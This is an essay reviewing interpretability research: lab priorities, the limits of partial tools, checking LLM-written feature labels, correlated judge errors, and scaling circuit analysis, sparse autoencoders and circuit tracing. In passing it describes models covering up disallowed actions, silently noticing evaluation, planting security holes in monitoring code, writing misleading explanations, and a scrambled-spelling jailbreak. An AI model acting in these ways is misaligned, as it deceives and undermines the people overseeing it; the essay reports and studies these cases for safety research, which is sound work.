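*Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) reports that the team's priorities have shifted substantially over the past year. The team now concentrates on research it expects to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Its main practical aims are to detect misalignment that a model doesn't put into words and to find the causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues some basic science, including work on how models think and how training in one situation affects their behaviour in others.

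One reason for the change is that Anthropic needs to explain things its models have already done. Lindsey mentions cyber exploits against real people and systems, and attempts to cover up disallowed actions. To explain such an incident, investigators often need to know what the model was "thinking" when it acted.

Another reason is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to a model's thinking. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. If a model can work out silently that it is being tested, or that a forbidden shortcut would succeed, someone who reads only the transcript may see nothing wrong.

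The DeepMind team advises researchers to start with the simplest method and move on if it fails. Reading the chain of thought was enough to explain Gemini 2.5 Pro's behaviour, but it will explain less if later models write down less of their reasoning. The advice still makes sense, but the failure is hard to notice because a transcript can look complete even when the decisive thought is missing.

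Lindsey justifies the change by what safety teams need, not by whether language models can supply the labour. But language models do much of the labour in some of Anthropic's newer methods. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) used activation verbalisers in checks on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. They found cases in which the model believed it was being evaluated but didn't say so, and confirmed their findings with other methods.

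The two teams also differ over when to use checkable tasks. According to the DeepMind post, Lindsey finds them valuable as a final check but of little help during the research. One project connected with his team began with the question "What is the Assistant?", where the Assistant is the character a chatbot plays. The researchers experimented without a clear goal for a month or two before they found a direction in the activations that seemed to represent this character. That gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening the direction made the model harder to manipulate into breaking its rules.

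Nanda and his colleagues normally recommend stopping after about two weeks to look for a task that would validate the work. They accept that Lindsey's group can reasonably be less strict because it has good judgement and is among the first to study each new frontier model. A researcher with an older public model is less likely to find something important by exploring freely.

### Impossible, or a poor use of the next year

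The claim that nobody can fully understand a frontier model is much stronger than the claim that trying to is a poor use of the next year. Nanda has come close to the stronger claim. After interviewing him in September 2025, Robert Wiblin reported that Nanda considered the most ambitious vision of the field "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that he saw no realistic world in which researchers understood enough to give robust guarantees.

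The post he co-wrote three months later is more cautious. It accepts that ambitious reverse-engineering might work with enough time and investment, and says the work should continue as one bet among several. Its main claim is that the next researcher to enter the field will probably do more good on safety-related tasks. The team wants results within about ten years, and gives extra weight to the possibility that AI will match human abilities within two to five. Lindsey's horizon of 6 to 18 months is also a judgement about timing, not about what is possible in the long run.

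Different evidence would count against each claim. If Cammarata's results hold up, they weaken the claim that full understanding is out of reach, but someone could accept them and still think this year's incidents should be explained first.

However, using language models to do the work could change how a team should spend the next year. Suppose that mapping a model would take 40 years of researchers' time. A team of 20 would have to work on nothing else for two years. If agents cut the human work to two researcher-years, the same team could do it with a tenth of a year's effort. The DeepMind post doesn't consider this possibility, and this may be the part of its argument that is now most out of date. Anthropic's team moved in the same direction a year later, when much more capable models were available, which suggests that help from language models had not yet changed the answer there. The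 calculation also assumes that the agents' map would be correct.

In the comments under *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objects that people can rarely foresee what a major discovery will be good for. The reader's examples are Newton and Darwin, who could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, let alone promised results within ten years. Nanda and his colleagues concede that this might be right, and they disagree among themselves about how much undirected research the field needs. They still think there is too much of it, because researchers enjoy it. But they say they find it hard to tell whether ambitious reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. This weakens their case, because where the next researcher should go depends on how many people already work in each area.

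### Whether partial tools can give assurance

Full reverse-engineering appealed to safety researchers partly because knowing everything a network could do would let them show that something was absent, such as a mechanism for deceiving people. A probe or a steering vector can reveal a problem, but finding no problem might only mean that nobody looked in the right place.

The DeepMind team's view of neural networks makes this objection more serious. In a footnote, the team suggests that networks have prominent, readable structure that drives much of their behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules that also affect performance. The team thinks interpretability has succeeded mainly on the readable structure, and is willing to ignore the messy rules or look for ways to limit the harm they could do. But a dangerous mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances could easily be among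 those rules.

Critics of *A Pragmatic Vision* also worry that practical tests will push out the research that might eventually fill this gap. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum post, argues that once researchers must beat simpler methods on a task score, only the work that scores best will survive, whether or not it produces understanding. The DeepMind team accepts understanding as a goal, as the hidden-goal experiment shows, but the risk is still real for work that improves understanding gradually and doesn't yet beat simpler methods on any task.

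Nanda replies that hoping to rule out deception for certain is a narrow view of how interpretability could help. If a developer catches a model putting a security hole in the code that monitors it, the developer needs to know whether the model was confused or acting deliberately, and may have to convince other people of the answer. Researchers can investigate one such event without a complete account of the network. Nanda adds that interpretability is "not a silver bullet" and that other kinds of safety work are also needed.

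Some commenters under the post defend the same position more broadly. One doesn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thinks a series of modest measures could reduce the risk a great deal.

The reassurance a partial tool can give depends on how often it would find the problem. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a model contains a certain dangerous mechanism, and uses a tool that would find it 60 per cent of the time and never raises false alarms. If the tool finds nothing, the chance falls to about 4 per cent. If a second tool with the same error rates also finds nothing, the chance falls below 2 per cent if the tools fail independently, but doesn't change if both miss the same cases. This is a reason to combine methods that work in different ways, and the DeepMind team counts evidence that is independent of other methods among interpretability's main strengths.

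The 60 per cent detection rate is the weak point in this calculation. Researchers can measure how often a tool detects flaws they trained into models on purpose, but accidental flaws may be harder to find. If the real rate is 10 per cent, a clean result should lower the developer's estimate only from 10 per cent to about 9. The pragmatists can therefore show that partial tools reduce risk, but not by how much. Although a worrying result may be a good reason to delay a release, a clean one is a much weaker reason to go ahead.

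Full reverse-engineering would have a similar problem, because a dangerous mechanism could be in the parts of the model it left out, such as the neurons that Cammarata can't yet explain.

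## The case that checking, not labour, is the limit

Language models have made explanations easy to produce, but researchers still need something to compare an explanation with to check whether it is correct. Some researchers think this checking is now the main obstacle to interpreting large models. If they are right, using more agents will produce more explanations of frontier models without making anyone much surer of what happens inside them.

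*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) makes the case most directly. It describes a program that helps people find faulty features and labels in a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Kim, Lee and colleagues call the usual procedure self-referential, because language models both write the explanations and evaluate them. In their view, agents that revise their hypotheses after each experiment have the same problem, since a language model still makes the final judgement and its errors may go unnoticed. They want people back in the process, but people are slow. The dictionaries they consider contain between 16,384 and 262,144 features. Earlier studies typically inspected about a hundred by hand, which is 0.6 per cent of the smallest dictionary and 0.04 per cent of the largest.

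*Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) makes a similar point about agents that work out what the parts of a circuit do. As these agents produce more explanations, and more complicated ones, evaluation methods have to keep up. Researchers can compare an agent's explanation with one published by human experts, but the experts' explanation may be subjective or incomplete, and the agent may have memorised it.

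An explanation can pass every available check and still be wrong, as work on the ARC-AGI-2 puzzles shows. In these puzzles, a solver sees a few demonstrations of a hidden rule and has to apply the rule to a new case. In *The Price of an Explanation* (Duéñez-Guzmán, Dueñez and colleagues, 2026), a language model solved 93 of 120 puzzles when it gave only an answer, but 68 when it was asked to write programs that could be run on the demonstrations. For 27 of the 28 puzzles that the model solved only with a bare answer, at least one of the program-based methods found a program that reproduced every demonstration but failed the test. The researchers conclude that the hard part is finding an explanation that generalises, not finding an explanation.

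A feature's label can fail in the same way. "French verbs" and "anything in French" might both fit the twenty passages an explainer received, and only more passages would show which label is right.

### What models can check for themselves

Optimists reply that language models can do the checking too. Cammarata wants researchers to run "experiments at agentic scale to test explanations". A neuron is in one respect easier to test than a puzzle. A puzzle solver has only the demonstrations, but a researcher can run the network on any amount of new text and check the explanation against the neuron's activation each time.

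The loop is less closed than Kim and colleagues suggest, because programs grade such tests against real activations. This is true of the judge used by Tigges and colleagues and of two of the three scores in Kim and colleagues' own system. The third score measures numerically how similar the label is to the passages, without a language-model judge.

The reply works well for questions about when a neuron or feature is active, but less well for the claims that matter most to safety researchers. Suppose a scorer can predict a feature's activations very accurately from the label "deception". The feature might be active when the model is deceiving someone, or whenever a text is about deceit, as in an honest summary of a detective novel. A researcher could distinguish these possibilities by asking the model to summarise the novel and then to lie about the weather. She would have to think of the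 experiment, but she would know the model was lying because she told it to. When a model misleads a user without being told to, nobody has a record of its intentions to check the label against.

Checking an explanation therefore takes both labour and a correct answer to compare it with. Language models can do most of the labour, but the network's activations provide the correct answer for only some claims.

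### The tool's error and the assistant's error

An explanation of a network can be wrong because the tool finds a feature or circuit that misrepresents the network, or because the assistant, a language model, misdescribes that feature or circuit. Cammarata makes a similar distinction in a list, quoted by Mowshowitz in *I Can See Everything*, of reasons why a neuron might seem to have no single meaning. The first two reasons are bad tools and the bad explanations that people create with them.

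Kim and colleagues separate the autoencoder's failures from those of the assistant that explains its features. One autoencoder failure is a feature that is active on unrelated texts. Another is what they call *incoherent splitting*, in which the autoencoder divides one concept between two features without any sensible boundary. In their example, two features are each active on an arbitrary subset of mathematical terms. The assistant's failures are omissions. It may miss a pattern in the spelling, or the topic or tone that the passages share. For example, if a feature is active on "freind", "adress" and "recieve", the pattern is misspelling, and the explanation "friendship and correspondence" would misdescribe a good feature.

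A low score can result from a bad label or a bad feature. A researcher needs to know which, because she can fix a bad label by asking for a new one but may have to retrain the autoencoder to fix a bad feature.

High scores can mislead too. An explainer that sees one of the two mathematical features will probably label it "mathematics", and the label will score well because the texts that activate the feature are mathematical. Suppose a researcher then switches the feature off to find out whether the model needs its concept of mathematics to solve an equation. The other feature still carries much of the concept, so the model solves the equation, and she wrongly concludes that the concept was not needed, even though the label was accurate. Kim and colleagues point out that tests of one feature at a time can't detect this problem, because each feature looks fine alone.

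The two errors can also partly cancel. An autoencoder's feature for mathematics may have arbitrary exceptions. For example, it may be inactive on "integral" because another feature is active there instead. An explainer that misses these exceptions and writes "mathematics" has described the feature badly, but may have described the network's own concept well. An explainer that lists every exception will score higher, even though the autoencoder introduced those exceptions. As explainers improve on such tests, their labels may therefore describe the autoencoder's features more accurately without describing the network's concepts any better.

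Cammarata reads neurons directly, which avoids the errors that a dictionary introduces, but the Titanic neuron shows that software can still produce a wrong interpretation of a neuron.

An investigation usually involves several steps, so errors of both kinds accumulate. Take an invented case in which a team wants to explain why a model gave a user false information. The explanation depends on five claims:

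- The features the team studied stand for something in the network.
- The labels describe those features correctly.
- Patching has identified the features that drove the answer.
- The agent has read the patching results correctly.
- The mechanism found on test prompts also operated in the real conversation.

If each of the five claims independently has a 90 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent. A reviewer who examined any single claim would usually find nothing wrong. Perfect assistants would make the second and fourth claims certain, but this would raise the chance that all five are right to only 73 per cent. To raise it to 90 per cent, each of the five claims would need about a 98 per cent chance of being right.

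The figure of 59 per cent assumes that mistakes are independent. If they tend to fall in the same investigations, more investigations are free of mistakes, up to 90 per cent in the extreme case. The team's conclusion can also be true despite a faulty step, so the chance that it is correct may be higher than the 59 per cent chance that the reasoning is sound.

### Looking for something rare

False alarms are a problem for a labeller looking for rare features, as they were for the judge that predicted when neurons fire. In another invented example, an auditor has a dictionary of 1,000,000 features, of which 200 concern deception. Her labeller catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. It therefore flags 180 features correctly and 9,998 incorrectly. Only about 1.8 per cent of the flagged features concern deception, even though the labeller was right about 99 per cent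 of the dictionary.

The list is still useful. At the five minutes per feature assumed earlier for reading examples by hand, one person could check it in about 850 hours, or five months of full-time work. If she judged every feature correctly, she would end up with all 180 deception features on the list. Finding the 20 that the labeller missed would be much harder, because only about one in 49,500 unflagged features concerns deception. Checking can therefore remove a labeller's false positives in a tolerable amount of time, but it can't quickly establish that nothing is missing.

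She might give the list to a second language model instead. If the second model has the same error rates and makes its mistakes independently, it will keep 162 of the 180 correct features and only about 100 of the incorrect ones, so 62 per cent of the new list will be right. But if it repeats half of the first model's false alarms, about 5,000 incorrect features will remain, and only 3 per cent of the list will be right. Testing each model alone would not show whether their mistakes are independent.

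### Correcting a judge's count

Researchers who report what share of a model is readable often rely on a judge that sometimes accepts unreadable features. They can correct for this if they know how often the judge goes wrong. Let *p* be the true share of readable features, *s* the rate at which the judge accepts readable ones, and *c* the rate at which it rejects unreadable ones. The judge accepts a share *s* of the readable features and a share 1 − *c* of the unreadable ones, so the share it calls readable, *q*, is

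q = ps + (1 − p)(1 − c)

and therefore

p = (q + c − 1) / (s + c − 1).

Suppose, with invented error rates, that a judge calls 90 per cent of features readable, including 95 per cent of those that really are. If it also rejects half of the unreadable ones, the true share of readable features is 89 per cent, so correcting for the judge's errors hardly changes the result. If it rejects only a fifth, the true share is 67 per cent. If it rejects only a tenth, the true share could be zero, because the judge would call 90 per cent of features readable even if none were.

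The 90 per cent is the same as Cammarata's estimate for Qwen3-32B, but the example doesn't correct his figure, since his essay gives neither error rate. It does show that he most needs to measure *c*. A judge that is good at finding a common thread in odd collections of text will accept most readable features and also many unreadable ones, so *s* will be high and *c* low.

Measuring *c* precisely takes a lot of checking. Suppose a researcher tests the invented judge on 50 features that she knows are unreadable, and it rejects 10 of them. Her estimate of *c* is 0.2, with a standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) of nearly 0.06. If *c* is within one standard error of her estimate, the true share of readable features is between 46 and 76 per cent. Testing 500 such features would narrow that range to between 62 and 70 per cent.

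She also has to find the unreadable features. If a third of the dictionary is unreadable, she would have to examine about 150 features by hand to find 50. She could make unreadable cases much faster by picking random directions or attaching labels to the wrong features, but these may be easier to reject than real unreadable features. If so, she would overestimate *c* and report too high a share of readable features.

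In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) recommend using a small set of trusted examples to estimate a language-model judge's accuracy and to identify the mistakes that judges share. This is good advice. A small set is enough to expose a very lenient judge, though it may not be enough to estimate accuracy precisely.

### Why agreement between models is weak evidence

Without a list of correct labels, a natural approach is to ask several models and trust whatever they agree on. Kim and colleagues borrow this method from qualitative research, in which several people interpret the same material separately and then compare results. They had three models, from Meta, OpenAI and Google, explain 16,384 features of Google's Gemma 2 9B, and scored how far the explanations matched. If each model writes a single phrase, the score is 1 when all three phrases match, one third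 when two match, and 0 when none do.

Agreement between models supports a label only to the extent that they would have disagreed if the label had been wrong. Language models learn from much the same text, go through similar further training, and are often wrong on the same cases. People who code the same interviews often share a culture and training, so their judgments aren't fully independent either.

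Hossain and colleagues measured this in a group of ten language-model judges. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.21, where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical errors. That sounds small, but it left the ten judges with about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The figure fits a standard formula, under which *n* judges with an average correlation of *r* are worth

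n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. At a correlation of 0.21, a hundred judges would be worth 4.6, and no number of them would be worth five. In up to 28 per cent of the comparisons in the study, someone who ignored the shared errors would have declared one system significantly better than another when the evidence didn't support it. The correlation for feature labels could be higher or lower, and it would be worth measuring.

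Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer substantially more often if both were accurate overall, or if they shared a developer or base architecture. A more capable explainer and scorer should make fewer mistakes, but they may share a larger proportion of those that remain. Part of the effect may be harmless, since some wrong answers are nearly right and good models may converge on those.

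Changing the type of judge may not help much either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of automatic judge, on grading work against written criteria. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even when they put more effort into each judgement. A decision model from another company showed a similar pattern. The study covers only two decision models and can't identify the cause, though shared training is one candidate. The human graders disagreed in some cases, so some of the apparent shared errors could be problems with the human grades.

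An explainer and a scorer can share errors even when a program compares the scorer's predictions with real activations. For example, if the explainer's label fails to mention that a feature responds to Bengali, a scorer with similar biases may choose test passages that contain no Bengali, and the incomplete label passes.

An explainer and a scorer built on the same model can also interpret a label in the same way, while a person reads it differently. Suppose a feature responds to curt refusals and the explainer labels it "subtly hostile". If the scorer also takes that phrase to mean curt refusals, its predictions will be accurate and the label will score high. A person who reads the label may imagine sarcastic passages instead. The score measures how well the label works for the scorer, which may be better than it works for the person who has to act on it.

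In Kim and colleagues' system, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B is one of the explainers and the only scorer. They acknowledge that a model may favour its own work, but argue that the danger is smaller here because the scorer classifies examples and never rates the quality of an explanation. That should stop the scorer from rewarding its own prose style. But an explanation could still score too well if it contains a phrase that Llama understands in the same unusual way when explaining and when scoring. Using a scorer from another developer would reduce this problem but not remove it.

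These mistakes are all unintentional, but an assistant might also write misleading explanations deliberately. Kim and colleagues consider this possibility another reason for human oversight.

### Where independent answers could come from

Kim and colleagues' own remedy is to have a person inspect a small number of features and sort them into well explained, badly explained and faulty. The program shows her the activating passages above the explanations, so that she can look for the pattern before reading them. It then trains a simple classifier on her decisions and applies it to the rest of the dictionary.

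The weakness is that the classifier never receives the passages. It decides whether a feature is well explained from eleven numbers that summarise the scores, the agreement among explainers and the feature's activations. If three explainers agree on the same wrong label and the scorer accepts it, these numbers will look much like those of a correctly labelled feature. The program sends people the features on which its classifiers are unsure or disagree, but a mistake that every language model shares may cause neither uncertainty nor disagreement. The method extends human judgement to the whole dictionary, but the mistakes that judgement was meant to catch could be the ones it is most likely to miss.

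Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford proposes a different test in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*. He argues that the ground truth for interpretability should be whether an explanation lets an expert see when something is wrong. In his example, a medical AI attributes a patient's fatigue to iron deficiency, and the explanation shows that it relied on how common the deficiency is in the patient's age group. The doctor knows that the patient belongs to a small group to which this assumption doesn't apply, so she can correct the system. Barez warns that a system trained only to make accurate predictions might produce explanations that sound right but don't help anybody catch errors.

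An explanation can pass this test without being true of the network. A printed list of common reasons for misdiagnosis might also have prompted the doctor to think about her patient's background. Barez also requires that changing the component identified as the cause should fix the problem, which is harder to satisfy by luck. If researchers weaken the supposed link between age and iron deficiency and the diagnosis doesn't change, the explanation was probably wrong or incomplete. His paper is a research agenda, so it doesn't yet show how often explanations would pass. The approach also depends on an expert who can recognise a bad answer. Doctors can often do this for a diagnosis, but nobody has comparable expertise in whether a model internally classified a conversation as a test.

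Researchers can get around the lack of an expert by planting the answer themselves, as in the hidden-goal experiment described earlier. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that had gained hidden behaviours through further training. They compared each altered model's neurons with those of the original version, and found that the neurons helped an auditor discover the behaviours. Elsewhere in the study, they chose neurons with either a Claude agent or a simple similarity search. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search did, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

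A team that plants a behaviour in a model can check whether the auditor found it, so it doesn't have to verify every neuron description. It can also measure how much the descriptions helped by rerunning the audit without them, or with them swapped between neurons. If the auditor does just as well with the swapped ones, the descriptions weren't helping, even if many models agreed on them.

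## Whether tools built on small models work on large ones

A labeller can only describe what a tool has found, so even perfect labels won't help if a sparse autoencoder misses a concept or a patching experiment identifies the wrong components. Researchers developed circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and circuit tracing on small models, and have since tried all three on much larger ones.

### Circuits in a 70-billion-parameter model

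A 2022 study of GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, found a well-known early circuit. Given "When Maria and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to", the model continues with "Maria". The researchers identified the attention heads that carry out the simple rule of choosing the name that has appeared only once.

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) tried similar methods on Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters, about 600 times as many. They studied how it answers multiple-choice questions. The model has to identify the right answer and then produce its letter, and they looked only at the circuit for the second step. Smaller versions of Chinchilla can't do the task. The version with 7 billion parameters chose the right letter 26 per cent of the time, about as often as guessing would, while the full model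 managed 68 per cent, so nobody could have found this circuit by studying the smaller versions.

Chinchilla has 80 layers, each with 64 attention heads and a block of neurons, which makes 5,200 components. Patching them one at a time would take thousands of runs, so the team used a single run to measure how much each component directly adds to the score of the right letter. This works because, if one scaling factor is held fixed, the model's score for each possible next token is a sum of contributions from all the components. The team found that 45 components, 32 heads and 13 blocks of neurons, supplied 80 per cent of the positive contributions. To check this, they ran the model on one question but replaced the outputs of all 45 with their outputs from another question. The model then mostly chose the letter that was right for the other question.

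Some of the 32 heads attend to the letter beside the correct answer and raise that letter's score. They depend on earlier heads that move information from the text of the correct answer to the end of the prompt. The later heads read the letter directly, although one might have expected the model to copy each letter onto the text of its answer and read it from there.

The team had more trouble working out what information the letter-finding heads use. It guessed that they use a letter's position in a list, such as "second item". It compressed the signals each head uses to pick a letter into three dimensions, which didn't harm performance on ordinary questions, and then altered the prompts. Changing the punctuation between the answers made little difference. When the team replaced A, B, C and D with random capital letters, the compressed signals recovered only between a third and half of the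 performance they should have. Chinchilla itself did badly when the labels were the numbers 1 to 4. Position in a list is therefore part of the explanation, but the heads also use something specific to the letters A to D.

This doesn't show that circuits become messier as models grow, because circuits in small models might do no better on the same test. As Lieberum and colleagues point out, earlier studies of small models mostly identified components and the connections between them, and paid less attention to what information passed along those connections.

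The team also had no satisfying explanation for why the two components with the largest direct contributions had much smaller effects when patched. It treated each block of neurons as one unit, though it suspected that the right units were single neurons or groups of them. Much of the later work on circuits uses features instead, which researchers first had to extract from large models.

### Larger dictionaries

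Bricken and colleagues had fitted their autoencoders to a one-layer model with 512 neurons, and it was unclear whether the method would work on a commercial model. Eight months later, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model, and fitted three autoencoders to the residual stream halfway through the model. Many features responded to the same concept in several languages. Some also responded to it in images, although the team had trained the autoencoders only on text.

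The features could also reveal intermediate steps in the model's reasoning. One prompt asked for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The team switched off features one at a time to see which mattered most for the answer, "Sacramento". The top five represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Los Angeles Lakers. The Lakers feature was the 70th most active on the prompt and the California feature was the 97th, so looking only at the most active features would have missed both. The team describes the example as somewhat cherry-picked.

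Larger dictionaries contained more unused features, defined as features that were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens.

| Features in the dictionary | Share unused | Features in use |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million |

Making the dictionary 32 times larger produced only about 11 times as many working features. Templeton and colleagues expected better training methods to reduce the waste.

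Even the largest dictionary lacked features for some concepts Claude knew. Claude could list every London borough, but the team found features for only about 60 per cent of them. Whether a concept had its own feature depended largely on how often it appeared in the training text. A dictionary with 12 million working features had roughly an even chance of including a concept that appeared once in 12 million tokens. By that rule, a dictionary would need about a billion working features to have the same chance of including a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

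A concept without its own feature may still be represented by a combination of other features. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. But a safety researcher who wanted to monitor a rare concept would have to know which combination to watch.

The team thought it was probably orders of magnitude short of finding all the features. Finding them in every layer with the methods of the time would have taken much more computing power than training Claude took.

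### What the reconstruction leaves out

One way to measure an autoencoder's error is by how much of the variation in a model's activations it reproduces. For Claude 3 Sonnet, the figure was at least 65 per cent. This doesn't mean the autoencoder captured 65 per cent of the model's concepts, because a few very large activation values can account for much of the variation, while an important concept can account for very little.

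A more informative test is to put the reconstruction back into the model and measure how much worse the model predicts text. When OpenAI did this with its 16-million-feature autoencoder for GPT-4, GPT-4 performed about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. People study GPT-4 rather than a weaker model partly for the abilities it gained from the extra computing power, and the autoencoder could be losing much of what produces them.

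The share of variation an autoencoder loses doesn't always show how much it will harm the model's predictions. *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) compared autoencoders fitted to different parts of Google's Gemma 3 models. The share lost was about the same everywhere, but predictions suffered more when the reconstruction replaced the residual stream than when it replaced the output of the attention heads or of a block of neurons. This is probably because later layers receive all their information through the residual stream, while an error in either of the other outputs affects only part of that information.

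### Bigger models or more layers

Since 2024, researchers have extended sparse autoencoders to larger models and to more layers within a model, but they have covered the largest models least completely.

Goodfire has fitted autoencoders to some of the largest open models. It fitted one to Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, and its *Under the hood of a reasoning model* presents two for DeepSeek R1, which has 671 billion parameters. Goodfire trained one of the R1 autoencoders on general reasoning problems and the other on mathematics.

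In February 2026, Goodfire's *Interpretability Infrastructure at Frontier Scale* described work on Kimi K2 Thinking, which has a trillion parameters. The main obstacle was recording enough activations. Recording them for 3 billion tokens would take about a year at 100 tokens per second. Goodfire's engineers modified software designed to serve large models to many users at once, and reached 14,000 tokens per second on a machine with eight graphics processors. Ten such machines could process the 3 billion tokens in six hours. The compressed activations from one layer took up about 33 terabytes, so 60 layers would require about 2,000 terabytes.

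Goodfire then trained an autoencoder on the recording and used its features to steer Kimi K2 Thinking while it was reasoning, so the method does run on a model this large. It is harder to tell whether the method captures as much of this model as it did of smaller ones, because Goodfire doesn't report the dictionary size, the share of unused features or the reconstruction error.

Goodfire's sample may contain too little text to learn features for rare concepts. A concept that appears once in a billion tokens would appear in it only about three times. Bricken and colleagues used 8 billion samples for their one-layer model, even though a larger model presumably has more features to find.

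Google DeepMind covered much smaller models more thoroughly. McDougall and colleagues fitted autoencoders at three places in every layer of five Gemma 3 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters. The autoencoders have about 16,000 or 256,000 features in most places and up to a million at four chosen layers. The team also adapted each autoencoder to the chat version of its model, using responses that version had written. This addresses a weakness of the Claude 3 Sonnet autoencoders, whose training data contained no conversations in the format Claude used.

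McDougall and colleagues say that researchers still don't agree on a reliable measure of autoencoder quality. They also list how much autoencoders miss, and how much this matters in practice, as an open problem. The release gives other researchers better tools for studying the problem, but it doesn't show that the problem has shrunk.

### How circuit tracing works

A dictionary lists a model's features but doesn't show how they affect one another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) developed a way to find these connections. They tested it on a small 18-layer model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they described as a frontier model.

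They first trained a *cross-layer transcoder*. An ordinary sparse autoencoder reconstructs a set of activations, whereas a transcoder takes the input to a block of neurons and predicts the block's output using a small number of active features. In the cross-layer version, a feature that takes its input from one layer can contribute to the predicted output of that layer's block and every later block. The largest transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features.

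Replacing all the blocks of neurons with the transcoder, while keeping the original attention heads, gives a *replacement model*. For the 18-layer model, the best replacement chose the same next token as the original on 50 per cent of test prompts. The team left out prompts on which the original was wrong or at least 80 per cent confident, so easy predictions did not inflate the figure.

A model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to any particular answer, so the team built a *local replacement model* for each prompt it studied. The team ran the original model, measured the transcoder's error at every layer and token, and added that error back in. It also fixed the attention patterns, which determine how much each head draws from each earlier token, at their values in the original run. The local replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original on that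 prompt. These corrections guarantee the match even if the transcoder uses a different mechanism from the model, so the match is not evidence that the mechanism is right.

With the attention patterns and some scaling factors fixed, the input to each feature becomes a simple sum. If an earlier feature *s* has activation a(s), and the connection from it to a later feature *t* has weight w(s,t), its contribution is

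A(s,t) = a(s) × w(s,t)

and the input to *t* is the total of all such contributions. A feature with an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, for example. An *attribution graph* is a diagram of these contributions, running from the tokens in the prompt, through the active features, to the possible next tokens. It also contains *error nodes*, which stand for the amounts added back in.

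About a hundred features are active on each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of connections. A program removes those with little influence on the answer. The remaining graph typically has a tenth of the nodes and explains 20 per cent less of the behaviour. Researchers then group similar features by hand and test the resulting account on the original model, for instance by switching off a feature to see whether the features after it change as the graph predicts.

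In one example, the model has to finish the acronym for "National Digital Analytics Group" after the prompt supplies the "N". In the graph, features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" feed features for producing their first letters, which feed a feature for producing "DAG". "National" has hardly any influence. The team suspects that it mainly affects the attention patterns, which the graph doesn't explain.

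### How often circuit tracing succeeds

Anthropic's researchers estimated that their graphs gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They built the method and judged the results themselves, but they had little reason to underestimate its success rate. The cases they published are successes, and they describe the tasks as simple and say that the method reveals only part of what happens on them.

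Attention causes many of the failures. Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku in which year the Second World War ended, with the options 1776, 1945 and 1865. Their attribution graph traced the answer "B" to a feature that is active after a "(B)" marking the right answer. It didn't show how the model had identified 1945 as correct. The team investigated further and found three "correct answer" features, but had to guess how these fitted into the mechanism.

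Lieberum and colleagues had at least partly explained how Chinchilla finds the right letter, using older tools that examine attention heads directly. Circuit tracing describes in more detail what passes through blocks of neurons, but it cannot explain some things that the older methods could. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge this for a simpler task, predicting "Sally" after "Aunt" because "Aunt Sally" appeared earlier in the text. They found that their graphs were essentially useless on many prompts because the method holds attention patterns fixed.

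Reconstruction errors also kept the team from tracing where a refusal came from. In one test, a user disguised a request for malicious software by scrambling the spelling and capital letters. The model refused, but almost all the nodes for the disguised words were error nodes. The transcoder had learned from ordinary text and was probably bad at reconstructing such an odd prompt. People who try to get around a model's safeguards often use odd prompts, so the method may be least reliable on some of the cases that matter most for safety.

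The graphs also leave out inactive features. In Haiku, features for familiar names suppress features for "can't answer". To explain why the model invented an answer, a researcher may need to know why a "can't answer" feature was inactive. The team got around this omission by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about an invented "Michael Batkin". The comparison works only if the researcher already has some idea of what to compare.

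A larger transcoder captures more of the model's computation but also splits it into more pieces, which researchers have to put back together. The team wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. Each feature covered only some of the contexts in which the model produces the word, and features became more specific as the transcoder grew.

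### Whether the traced steps are the real ones

Even a clear graph may misrepresent the steps the original model takes. The team tested this by making the same change in the local replacement and the original model. The effects were reasonably similar one layer later but diverged considerably over further layers. Short links are therefore easier to trust than a long chain, unless experiments on the original model have confirmed the chain.

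The cross-layer design can also hide steps in the model's computation. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", a graph made with a separate transcoder for each layer contained a path through seven Copenhagen features. The cross-layer version reduced these to features in the first layer. That makes the graph much easier to read, but if the original model builds up the concept over several layers, the graph no longer shows those steps.

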